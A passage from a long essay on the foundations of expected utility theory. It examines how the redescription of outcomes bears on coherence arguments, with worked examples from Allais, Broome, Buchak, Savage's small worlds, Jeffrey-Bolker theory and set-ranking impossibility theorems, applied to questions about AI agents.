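Someone still has to choose the width. In Abel's experiments with a simulated taxi, a tolerance between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without hurting the agent's performance, but larger tolerances made it perform worse. According to Abel, this is because the taxi earns a reward only by reaching its goal, so it can earn nothing once the grouping merges states it needs to tell apart. Likewise, too coarse a partition of trajectories could put a success and a failure in the same class and make sensible behaviour look arbitrary.

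Some selectors score individual states instead of whole trajectories, and equal scores are then not enough to put two states in the same class. Two positions of a robot's arm might earn the same reward now, even though one leads to a broken vase. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) describes Dean and Givan's method for handling this, which starts by grouping states that have equal rewards for every action. It then splits any group whose members behave differently in the model of the environment, and repeats this until no group contains such differences. A twitch that nobody cares about for its own sake can therefore still put two states in different classes because of its consequences.

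### Too many selectors

Adding a selector can split classes but never merge them, because trajectories stay in the same class only if every selector scores them equally. Suppose three selectors score the twitching robot. The first scores only the direction of the first twitch, the second only that of the second twitch, and the third only that of the third. Each selector alone divides the eight trajectories into two classes of four. Together they put each trajectory in its own class, so we can again give LRL a utility of 1 and everything else 0. In general, k pass-or-fail selectors can produce up to 2ᵏ classes, so ten could separate 1,024 trajectories.

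Economists who test theories of consumer choice see a similar effect. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) divides the bundles of goods that consumers could buy into as few patches as possible, with each patch lying entirely on, above or below each budget plane. A budget plane consists of the bundles that cost exactly what the consumer has to spend. Two choices from the same budget that fall in the same patch directly reveal the same preferences, so the test can treat them as equivalent. Not counting crossing points, there are four patches for two goods and two budget lines that cross, and nine if a third line crosses both at new points. Economists know which budgets they are testing, but Wei Dai's definition includes every optimisation process in our light-cone.

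With so many processes, some are bound to select for odd things. An artist might breed robots for the rhythm of their twitches. A tester who suspects that R contains a hidden message might retrain any robot that produces R. The word "likely" in Wei Dai's definition presumably excludes the rarest cases, but requiring equal scores does not. We would have to decide which processes to include, perhaps only those with a real chance of changing the agent in question.

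The agent itself is the hardest selector to classify. It seems to qualify as one, because Yudkowsky listed an agent's efforts to change itself among the pressures that would remove incoherence. Suppose the robot rewrites its own program to make sure that it twitches according to R. It is then an optimisation process that distinguishes R from R′, so the partition must put them in different classes. A utility function over classes can then favour R, and the behaviour that Wei Dai wanted to exclude counts as coherent because the robot cares about it. To draw the classes, we would need to know what the agent cares about, which is part of what we hoped to learn from its choices.

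If we exclude the agent and count only outside selectors, then a robot that pays a cent to follow R instead of R′ is paying for nothing, even if it wants R most. By the same standard, people would often be paying for nothing when they spend money on hobbies.

An agent can still fail the coherence test when outcomes include the agent itself. Suppose in three separate runs the robot pays to follow R instead of R′, R′ instead of R″, and R″ instead of R. If it distinguishes trajectories only by their twitches and their cost, the three sequences recur across menus as the fruits did, and its preferences form a cycle. To count as coherent, the robot would also have to care about something that differs between the runs, such as the date or the sequence it turned down.

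## How else could one decide which differences between outcomes count?

Almost any apparent violation of the axioms disappears if we describe the outcomes finely enough, using details such as "the sequence it turned down". Philosophers and economists call this redescription, or reindividuation, and have been arguing about when it is legitimate since long before Wei Dai proposed the partition.

### Redescribing the Allais choices

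A review of Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* presents Allais's puzzle with three prizes: bad, OK and good. In the best-known version these are nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

| Lottery | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| L2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| L3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| L4 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3, as in the version with a hundred tickets, and no utilities for the sums of money fit both preferences. For example, if u(nothing) = 0 and u($1 million) = 10, the first preference requires u($5 million) to be less than 11, and the second requires it to be more than 11.

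Now count "nothing, after giving up a sure million" as an outcome of its own. It can occur only in L2. Give it a utility of −30, and give $5 million a utility of 13. The expected utilities are then

- L1: 10
- L2: 0.01 × (−30) + 0.89 × 10 + 0.1 × 13 = 9.9
- L3: 0.11 × 10 = 1.1
- L4: 0.1 × 13 = 1.3

Both preferences now fit the axioms. This assumes a very large regret, three times as bad as a million dollars is good, but the axioms set no limit on its size.

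Details other than regret could also distinguish the outcomes. *Why MEU?*, a textbook chapter on maximising expected utility, describes someone who faces the puzzle near the end of life. The draw will take place after this person's death, and the money will go to their children, who will never learn how they got it. Nobody will feel any regret, yet the person may still prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. In that case, the description of the outcome should include the fact that the person took an avoidable risk.

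The chapter also uses an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother can give a treat to Abbie, give it to Ben, or toss a coin for it, and she strictly prefers the coin. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preference, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't be greater than both. But the mother values fairness, and "Abbie gets it by a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets it because her mother chose her".

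Yudkowsky was less patient with people who defend the Allais choices by saying they value the feeling of certainty. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he grants that feelings are worth something, but points out that this one lasts about a minute and may cost the chooser a good chance of another $4 million. His argument is about how much the feeling is worth, so it doesn't rule out counting the feeling as part of the outcome.

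### Broome's argument

If an avoidable risk can make otherwise identical outcomes count as different, it is hard to see what couldn't. The philosopher John Broome turned this into an argument in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, named after David Hume, believes that no single preference is irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. An extreme Humean adds no further restriction, while a moderate Humean holds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as a cycle. Expected utility theory is usually moderate in this sense, since its axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are for.

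Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. If we split "home" in two, his ranking becomes

home, not cowardly ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, cowardly.

Redescribing the outcomes removes the cycle from Maurice's preferences, and most people find him reasonable enough. But any agent can do the same. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes, and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Without some limit on redescription, transitivity therefore rules out no pattern of choices.

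Broome argued that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that would make it reasonable to prefer one to the other. He also considered letting people split outcomes as they like but requiring them to be indifferent where no such difference exists, which has much the same effect. Both versions imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, which a Humean can't accept. Broome concluded that moderate Humeans must either become extreme or stop being Humeans.

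For Broome, a difference justifies a preference if it makes one outcome better than the other. If it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay at home, Maurice may count staying home after refusing the mountains as a different outcome from staying home otherwise. But it is hard to tell which differences qualify. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, changes the story so that Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can't tell whether this silliness makes the outcome worse until we know whether it is reasonable for Maurice to mind it, which is what the rule was supposed to settle.

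Broome's rule is also a poor guide to what an unfamiliar agent will do, because it concerns what an agent could rationally want, and a machine might want things that no one could justify.

### Letting the agent decide

The natural Humean reply is that Maurice's own concerns should determine which differences between outcomes count. Filipović discusses Mamou's version, on which decision theory starts only once some other theory has supplied a description containing everything that matters to the agent. Cowardice either matters to Maurice or doesn't, so he can't switch descriptions whenever his preferences form a cycle.

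Filipović objects that this would make nearly everyone count as consistent. Herb, for example, is an investor whose only objective is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. If Herb's feelings determine which outcomes differ, then "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" is a different outcome from "Fiat instead of Renault", and his preferences are consistent. When the same interests both rank the outcomes and determine how many there are, they will seldom conflict.

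James Dreier, another philosopher, proposed a stricter test. Maurice ranks "home, not cowardly" above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, so if his preferences are transitive, he also prefers "home, not cowardly" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home counts as cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine it, and if he finds that he would rather climb, his preferences are still intransitive.

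Filipović replies that Herb could pass this test too, as long as he has the right imaginary preferences. That is true, but he would have to actually have them, and an agent whose choices went in a circle because of a fault might not. The more serious limitation is that Dreier's test relies on preferences that no choice can reveal, so someone who can only watch what the agent does cannot use it.

*Why MEU?* gives a more practical answer to the charge of emptiness. Scientists can seldom test a hypothesis without background assumptions, and we often have good evidence about what people want. We can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win, and we can then find plenty of moves that don't maximise expected utility. Likewise, if we have good evidence that Herb wants only a high return, his cycle is a mistake by his own standard, whatever he feels about Volkswagen. This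 verdict depends on the evidence about Herb's aims, which has to come from somewhere other than the three choices in dispute.

Filipović prefers to give up fine redescription and to treat outcomes as things an agent can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Staying at home is then the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. How an outcome came about can still matter, since $100 received as a gift differs from $100 stolen whatever the alternatives were. The drawback is that Maurice's preferences are intransitive again, which Filipović accepts by denying that rationality always requires transitivity.

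Money pumps can't settle which description of the outcomes is correct. Suppose Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip, pays to exchange it for Rome, then pays again to stay at home. The trader now offers him the mountains, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. Broome thought this unfair, and compared the trader to someone who steals a man's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has used no trick or special knowledge, only Maurice's preferences. Both sides agree that the pump depends on describing outcomes coarsely. We have to decide that the two mountaineering trips are the same before we can say that Maurice lost money for nothing.

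### Buchak's risk-weighted agents

Buchak responds to Allais by changing the theory instead of the outcomes. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent has utilities, probabilities and also a function r that represents its attitude to risk. For a lottery over three prizes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

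To value a gamble, the agent starts from the worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25.

With this cautious r and utilities of 0, 10 and 13 for the three prizes, L1 is worth 10 and L2 is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.1² × 3 = 9.831. L3 is worth 0.11² × 10 = 0.121, and L4 is worth 0.1² × 13 = 0.13. These values match the common preferences for L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, without counting regret or splitting "nothing" into separate outcomes.

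Richard Pettigrew defended the orthodox theory in a series of blog posts, the third of which, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), discusses redescription. He argued that expected utility theory can capture the preferences of Buchak's agents if the outcomes are fine enough. One simple way to do this is to let each outcome include the lottery it came from. L2 has an ordinary expected utility of 10.2 and a risk-weighted value of 9.831. If we subtract the difference, 0.369, from the utility of every prize won in L2 to account for the risk, the two values become equal. Making the corresponding adjustment for every other lottery makes the two theories agree on every comparison.

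In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that her agents are rational and that expected utility theory can't capture their preferences. Part of the disagreement is about whether an attitude to risk belongs in the evaluation of whole lotteries or of individual prizes. The spread of the prizes is a feature of a whole lottery, and Buchak's r treats it that way. The redescription includes it in each prize, so that a million dollars from L2 is worth less than a million dollars from L1.

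The redescription also predicts less, unless we use Buchak's function to calculate the deduction for each lottery. Her agent has a single r for all lotteries, so we can infer something about its other choices from a few of them. If we can choose a separate deduction for each lottery, we can fit any ranking of lotteries. This is a reason to prefer r for predicting an agent, even if Pettigrew is right that the other description is always available.

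### Lotteries that cannot exist

Fine outcomes also create a problem for the theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof needs preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, and some of these lotteries may be impossible. *Why MEU?* gives the example of the mother with one treat. Two of her outcomes are "Abbie gets it without any chance process" and "Ben gets it without any chance process". A lottery between these would be a chance process whose results come about without one, so she can hardly have a preference about it.

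The same thing happens to the −30 in the Allais example. The usual way to measure it is to find a lottery between $1 million and "nothing, after giving up a sure million" that is as good as ordinary nothing. With the utilities above, that lottery gives a 75% chance of the million. But the person can give up a sure million only if one is on offer, and then choosing nothing would also mean giving it up, so it wouldn't be ordinary nothing. No one could present this choice, so the −30 is based only on the two preferences it was meant to explain.

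Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, finds a similar problem in Savage's theory, even when the outcomes are plain sums of money. Savage's agent has preferences over acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. Suppose someone can own a firm or not, and either choice may yield $100 or $0. This gives four possible states of the world, and so 2⁴ = 16 acts. Some of these acts assign an outcome that neither choice could produce, such as $100 when both choices yield $0, or $0 when both yield $100. Excluding them leaves only 4 of the 16 acts, and rules out the act that gives $100 in every state.

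Schipper considers three repairs and finds each unsatisfactory. We could leave out the possibilities that cause trouble, but this assumes without evidence that the agent gives them no weight. We could keep only the four possible acts, but then we would have far fewer choices from which to infer the agent's beliefs. Or we could allow impossible acts and treat them like badly drafted contracts. People do sign such contracts, but it is unclear what signing one reveals.

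Redescribing what might happen, without changing the outcomes, can also make seemingly incoherent choices coherent. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on green, but would rather win it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours fit both preferences. Schipper adds a small doubt about the rules, equivalent to one extra ball in 91, in which case only the two popular bets pay. With 30 balls of each colour, red is then worth about $34 and green about $33, while "green or blue" is worth about $67 and "red or blue" about $66, so both popular choices maximise expected utility.

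### Resources and computation

The AI discussion produced two other ways to limit the outcomes. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed one in a review posted under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argued that coherence theorems tacitly assume resources, such as money, energy or time, that an agent can exchange for other things it wants. We can then infer an agent's preferences from how it uses those resources. If it uses up resources to get from Y to X, it prefers X. If it reaches a result that it could have reached with fewer resources in every case, no utility function of the relevant kind describes it.

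The agent needn't value the resource for its own sake. Yudkowsky's essay describes Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. Suppose Robert spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave him $900,000. Wasting money is a failure by his own standard because he could use it to save lives.

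Shah replied that this adds assumptions. There must be resources, the agent must have no preferences about how it uses them, and it must want other things that they can affect. He agreed that the theorems have consequences under these assumptions. Wentworth acknowledged that the resources have to be assumed separately from the theorems, but thought that nearly every goal requires some and that limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium, for example, has to use energy efficiently. By the end the two mostly agreed that it is often easy to say what the resources are for a particular system, and that the argument is weak only when it isn't about a particular system.

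Wentworth's rule only partly settles which differences between outcomes count. We need to know which results are the same before we can say that an agent could have reached the same result with fewer resources. For example, if a passenger's memory of three taxi rides is part of the result, there was no cheaper way to get it.

David Krueger, who had corrected Shah's formula, suggested that physics might instead limit which differences between outcomes count. A policy that responded to each history in a separate, arbitrary way would be a look-up table larger than the universe, so no one will build it. Real agents have to treat many histories alike, and Krueger thought this would push them towards caring about states.

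An agent with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ internal configurations, and if two histories leave it in the same configuration, it will respond the same way to whatever comes next. An agent with 10 bits has at most 1,024 configurations, so the toy world with 10³² trajectories would have at least one group of about 10²⁹ trajectories that this agent couldn't tell apart.

But limited memory doesn't determine which histories an agent groups together. Shah answered that someone could still build the twitching robot, which needs almost no computation. An agent could also use a few bits to count its taxi rides and none to track its money. Krueger claimed only that departures from sensible goals tend to become harder to build as agents become more capable, and he said he was unsure how far such departures could go. Limited memory is much better evidence that agents group histories somehow than that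 they group them as we would.

### The taxi cycle under each rule

The verdict on the taxi passenger's $150 round trip depends on the rule. Several of the verdicts are conditional because they depend on facts about the passenger or its surroundings that the rule can't provide.

| Rule | What separates two outcomes | Verdict on the taxi cycle |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Any difference at all | Coherent |
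| Broome's rule | A difference that justifies a preference | Incoherent, unless something about the trip makes it worth having |
| The agent's concerns | A difference the agent cares about | Incoherent, unless it cares about the route or the city it turned down |
| Filipović's rule | A difference that doesn't depend on the alternatives | Intransitive over cities, but possibly rational |
| Wei Dai's partition | A difference that some selector is likely to notice | Incoherent, if selectors ignore the route and the agent wants to keep its money |
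| Wentworth's rule | A difference in resources or in what they buy | Incoherent, unless the rides are part of what it is buying |
| Krueger's argument | A difference that the agent's memory can register | Undecided, since very little memory is enough to go in circles |

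## When does a preference over detailed outcomes carry over to classes?

Suppose we use one of these rules to sort trajectories into classes. The agent may still care about differences within a class. Wei Dai's partition, for example, depends on what selectors notice, not on what the agent wants. An agent that is coherent over trajectories can then look incoherent over classes, so we need to know when its preferences carry over.

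### Two sufficient conditions

Let u(t) be the agent's utility for trajectory t, and let an act be anything the agent can choose, such as a policy or a lottery ticket. Act a gives each trajectory t a probability Pₐ(t). The probability of a class K, Pₐ(K), is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Within K, the weight of t is wₐ(t) = Pₐ(t)/Pₐ(K), the probability of t given that something in K happens. Grouping the terms of the expected utility by class gives

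EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(t)·u(t) = Σ Pₐ(K)·Vₐ(K), where Vₐ(K) = Σ wₐ(t)·u(t).

The three sums run over trajectories, classes and the members of K respectively. Vₐ(K) is the average utility of K under act a. A utility function over classes has only one number for each class, so it can replace u if Vₐ(K) is the same for every act. Either of two conditions guarantees this:

- Equal values: every trajectory in K has the same utility v. The weights within K sum to one, so Vₐ(K) = v.
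- Fixed weights: every act that can lead to K gives its members the same weights w(t). Then Vₐ(K) = Σ w(t)·u(t), which doesn't depend on a.

If each class meets at least one condition, expected utility over classes ranks acts exactly as expected utility over trajectories does. Neither condition is necessary, because Vₐ(K) can also stay the same by coincidence. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 has the same average as a certain 5.

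The lemonade drinker from earlier shows how fixed weights can fail. Suppose lemonade is worth 10 on a hot afternoon and 2 on a cold one, while cocoa is worth 3 and 7. If the person orders in advance, with a 50% chance of heat whichever drink they order, lemonade is worth 6 on average and cocoa 5, so their preferences carry over to the two classes of drink. If they look at a thermometer first, the weights within "lemonade" change from one occasion to the next, and so does their choice.

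If we group outcomes so that each selector gives the same score to every outcome in a class, the selectors' own preferences always carry over to the classes. For example, a firm that ranks traders by expected profit has coherent preferences over classes defined by profit, but its traders may not if they also care about how they made the money.

### A cycle that costs the agent nothing

Suppose class A is a day at the beach and contains two trajectories, one with sunshine, worth 10 to the agent, and one with rain, worth 0. Class B is a day at a museum, and every trajectory in it is worth 5. Class C is a day at the cinema, and every trajectory in it is worth 4. The forecast gives a 60% chance of sunshine on Saturday and 30% on Sunday.

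Saturday at the beach is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent prefers it to the museum. It prefers the museum to the cinema. But Sunday at the beach is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent prefers the cinema to Sunday at the beach. If we class the days only by destination, the agent prefers the beach to the museum, the museum to the cinema, and the cinema to the beach. No utilities for the three classes fit these preferences, although the agent has maximised expected utility every time.

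Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for the beach on Sunday and a trader offers it a series of exchanges.

| The agent gives up | It receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Beach on Sunday (3) | Cinema (4) | 1 |
| Cinema (4) | Museum (5) | 1 |
| Museum (5) | Beach on Saturday (6) | 1 |

If the fee for each exchange is worth 0.5, the agent ends with 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, more than the 3 it started with. An observer who sees only destinations would see the agent pay three times to exchange a beach ticket for a beach ticket, and might conclude that this was a money pump.

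The observer could check by trying to run the pump again. The trader would have to get the agent to exchange Saturday's ticket for Sunday's, and the agent would refuse to give up 6 for 3 without compensation. An agent whose preferences were really circular wouldn't need compensation. The check is less reliable if the forecast can change. If Saturday's chance of sunshine falls to 30% after the agent has bought the ticket, the agent may pay to repeat the trades. But an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way doesn't expect the forecast to get worse, so the trader couldn't plan this without knowing something the agent doesn't.

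A slightly finer partition removes the cycle. We can split the beach class into sunny and rainy days, so that the members of each class have equal values, or split it by day of the week, so that the weights within each class are fixed. Either way we need four classes, far fewer than the finest partition has.

Someone who tests an agent for coherence usually doesn't know its utilities, so they can't check for equal values, but they can try to keep the weights fixed. In the fruit test described earlier, this means taking every apple from the same barrel. If the apples were mostly sweet in the first run and mostly bruised in the third, the agent's cycle might not be a mistake, just as the trip to the beach wasn't. Coarse classes can also hide real mistakes, because a cycle among three trajectories in the same class never shows up as a preference between classes.

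### Preferences over propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory in which a class has a value that depends on the probabilities of its members. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that preferences in this theory attach to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". A proposition corresponds to the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If we treat each trajectory as a possible world, a proposition is an outcome class.

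Let P(A) be the agent's probability for A and U(A) its utility. If A and B are disjoint, meaning that they have no trajectory in common, the utility of their union is

U(A ∪ B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This is the utility the agent expects if it learns only that A or B is true. For example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.18 to a swim without cramp, worth 10, and 0.02 to a swim with cramp, worth −20. The swim is worth (0.18 × 10 − 0.02 × 20)/0.2 = 7. The value of a swim with cramp itself depends on the chance of drowning. In Bolker's version, every proposition can be split further in this way, so there are no most detailed outcomes whose values are independent of the agent's beliefs.

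There is no cycle in the beach example under this theory. "Beach on Saturday" and "beach on Sunday" are separate propositions, worth 6 and 3. If the agent thinks they are equally probable, "a day at the beach" is worth 4.5, which places it below the museum and above the cinema. The apparent cycle arose because we treated choices about the two narrower propositions as evidence about the broader one.

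The agent must have complete, transitive and suitably continuous preferences that satisfy two more axioms. The averaging axiom requires the union of two disjoint propositions to rank between them. If the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer A to A ∪ B and A ∪ B to B. If A and B are equally good, their union must be as good as each of them. This gives us another test for incoherence over classes, because an agent that would rather learn "museum or cinema" than learn either one violates the axiom.

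Averaging is weaker than the independence axiom because each proposition keeps the probability that the agent gives it, so we can't mix propositions in any proportions we like. Broome notes that other theories require the agent to rank gambles such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Impossible gambles like this caused the problem for finely described outcomes discussed earlier. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* favours Jeffrey's framework partly because it doesn't require an agent to rank things it is certain can't happen.

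The remaining axiom, impartiality, is harder to justify. Suppose A and B are disjoint and equally good, and combine each with a third disjoint proposition C that is better or worse than they are. If A ∪ C and B ∪ C are equally good, A and B must be equally probable, because each moves the average equally far from the value of C. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever C we use. Broome points out that this explanation assumes the averaging formula, which the axioms are supposed to support, though one of Savage's postulates has the same weakness. *On expected utility, part 4* (Carlsmith, 2022) quotes Jeffrey's defence: "The axiom is there because we need it." Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains that averaging and continuity alone allow preferences that no pair of probability and utility functions can represent through the averaging formula.

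Even when all the axioms hold, preferences usually don't determine the agent's probabilities. If P and U represent the preferences, so do

P′ = P × (cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

as long as ad − bc is positive, cU + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose X and Y cover all the possibilities, each has a probability of 0.5, and their utilities are 1 and −1. Setting a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5 gives X a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3, and gives Y a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2. The overall average is still 0. As long as no part of X or Y had an original utility of −2 or less, every preference between propositions is the same as before.

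An observer who knew only these preferences couldn't tell whether the agent thought X had a 50% or a 75% chance. The probabilities are unique if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, in which case c must be 0. We could also find out by asking the agent which of two propositions it thinks more likely. Either way, we need more than ordinary preferences between classes to learn how an agent weights their members.

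People also disagree about what the weights should measure. Broome describes someone who must be nice or nasty to a twin who thinks very much as they do. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the twins act alike. Then "I act nicely" is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But each twin gets more by acting nastily, whatever the other does, and acting nicely doesn't influence the other. Most people who have considered such cases therefore think the theory gives the wrong advice. Broome suggests using it to judge how good a proposition would be if true, and leaving open whether we should also use it to choose. Someone predicting an agent's behaviour needs to find out whether the agent weights trajectories by what its act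 is evidence for or by what its act would cause.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage's theory distinguishes acts from their consequences, but Savage doubted anyone could describe a consequence completely. In principle a person has only one decision, how to live, but people divide it into smaller decisions and treat each as if it were self-contained. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, called these simplified decision problems small worlds and asked when they give the same answers as the full problem, or grand world.

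Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and no car is worth much if an illness in the family leaves Jones short of money. So although we would normally treat the three options as certain results, a small-world "consequence" such as owning the convertible is an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. The states of a small world are classes too, because each one groups many states of the grand world.

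One of Savage's mathematical examples, adapted here to Jones, shows what can go wrong. Let x measure how sunny next summer will be, with Jones thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Owning the convertible has an advantage of 2x over owning nothing, which averages 1. Jones can enter a draw that pays out a convertible if x is above ½, or one that pays out if x is below ½. The expected gains are 0.75 and 0.25, so Jones prefers the first draw. If we assume that a convertible is always worth the same, we will infer from these gains that Jones thinks a sunny summer is three times as likely as a dull one, even though Jones thinks they are equally likely.

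In general, if h is the better prize and g the worse, the probability we infer for an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g | B) is the average advantage of h over g if B happens. Jones's choices between such draws satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so no test of coherence within the small world would reveal the error. Savage called this kind of small world a pseudo-microcosm. In a true microcosm, Q(B) = P(B) for every event.

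Adding a cash prize whose value doesn't depend on the weather exposes the error. Jones is indifferent between winning the cash in a sunny summer and winning it in a dull one, but still prefers to win the convertible in a sunny one. This violates Savage's requirement that the choice of which event to bet on shouldn't depend on the prize. Jones therefore looks incoherent in the small world despite being coherent in the grand one.

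A small world is reliable if the advantage of one prize over another is the same, on average, whichever small-world event happens:

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g).

Savage identified two cases in which this holds. In the first, which corresponds closely to equal values, the value of each prize is constant. In the second, which corresponds closely to fixed weights, the events are independent of everything that affects the prizes' value, as when someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. Savage thought the risk of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but couldn't find a practical test for one that didn't require taking the grand world "much too seriously". According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later said that the discussion of small worlds reflected an awareness of the difficulty of assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

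Describing outcomes in more detail can also change what someone chooses. Suppose Jones thinks the convertible is worth about 7 and the sedan 6, and is about to buy the convertible. Jones then considers the holiday, which has a 30% chance of happening. The convertible is worth 10 if it happens and 4 if it doesn't, which averages 5.8. That is less than the sedan's 6, so Jones buys the sedan. An ideal agent would have valued the convertible at 5.8 from the start, so spelling out the details wouldn't have changed its choice.

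*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) criticises Savage for relying on this ideal. It treats such reversals as a normal part of deliberation, in which people start with a small model and enlarge it over time. An agent might therefore favour one act now and, after more thought, a second act that would guarantee a loss if combined with the first. According to the essay, this is harmless because nobody who had committed to the first act would then add the second. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) likewise holds that people construct small worlds. On this view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy with a game of chance, and the analogy may be poor.

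Enlarging the model doesn't guarantee that it matches the agent's own model. Schipper's list of states specifies the result of every action, but he says that even this is a small world because it covers only the actions and consequences relevant to the decision at hand. He warns analysts to expect serious errors about which axioms a person violates unless they would bet their entire wealth that the person sees the problem exactly as they do.

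### Ranking classes without probabilities

So far we have assumed that the agent has probabilities for the trajectories within a class. Suppose instead that it knows only how it ranks the individual trajectories and which of them each class contains. Economists call this problem "ranking sets of objects". *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) distinguishes three interpretations of a set: the agent receives everything in it, chooses one member, or receives one member that it has no say in choosing. Only the last matches an outcome class whose details the agent can't control.

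Two principles seem reasonable on this reading:

- Dominance: adding an object better than everything in a set makes the set strictly better, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set strictly worse.
- Independence: if set S is strictly better than set T, and we add the same new object to both, then S with the object is still at least as good as T with it.

In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that the two principles conflict. If an agent ranks six or more objects without ties, no complete and transitive ranking of all the nonempty sets of those objects satisfies both principles. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) adds that rankings that satisfy both exist for five objects or fewer.

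The proof numbers the objects 1 to 6, from worst to best, and first shows that any set is exactly as good as the pair formed by its best and worst members. If we remove the best member from a set of at least three, what remains is better than the worst member alone, by dominance. If we then add the best member back to both sets, independence implies that the whole set is at least as good as the pair. The same argument in reverse, starting by removing the worst member, shows that the pair is at least as good as the whole set.

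If {4} were better than {2, 5}, adding 1 to both would make {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. Since only the best and worst members matter, {1, 2, 3, 4} would then be at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which violates dominance. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}, and therefore better than {3}. Adding 6 to both makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. Again, since only the best and worst members matter, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. This also violates dominance, because the first set only adds 2, which is worse than every member of the second.

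The theorem doesn't prevent an agent from ranking the classes of a single partition, because those classes never overlap. Both principles compare sets before and after we add an object, and these sets do overlap. The conflict matters if we want an agent's rankings to be consistent across different partitions, for example as new selectors split old classes.

Probabilities make it easier to see which principle to give up. Suppose that all trajectories are equally probable, that S contains one trajectory worth 6, and that T contains two, worth 5.5 and 5. S has the higher average, 6 against 5.25. If we add a trajectory worth 0 to both, the averages become 3 and 3.5, so T is now better, and an agent that reverses its ranking has made no mistake. Jeffrey's formula satisfies dominance but can violate this form of independence, because a bad addition lowers the average of a small class more than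 that of a large one.

Other combinations of principles are also inconsistent. Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik showed that a version of independence that keeps strict preferences strict conflicts with dominance, even when the agent may leave some sets unranked. Geist and Endriss used a program that checks logical formulas to search about a million combinations of 20 principles, with up to eight objects, and found 84 minimal impossibility theorems. One of these covers four principles that earlier authors had wrongly claimed were consistent.

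### Classes of histories in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers need classes of histories because no complete history ever repeats, so an agent can't learn what follows one by counting past cases. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) studies agents that sort histories into a small number of classes and treat each class as a state. He asks whether the best policy for this simplified problem is also good for the original one.

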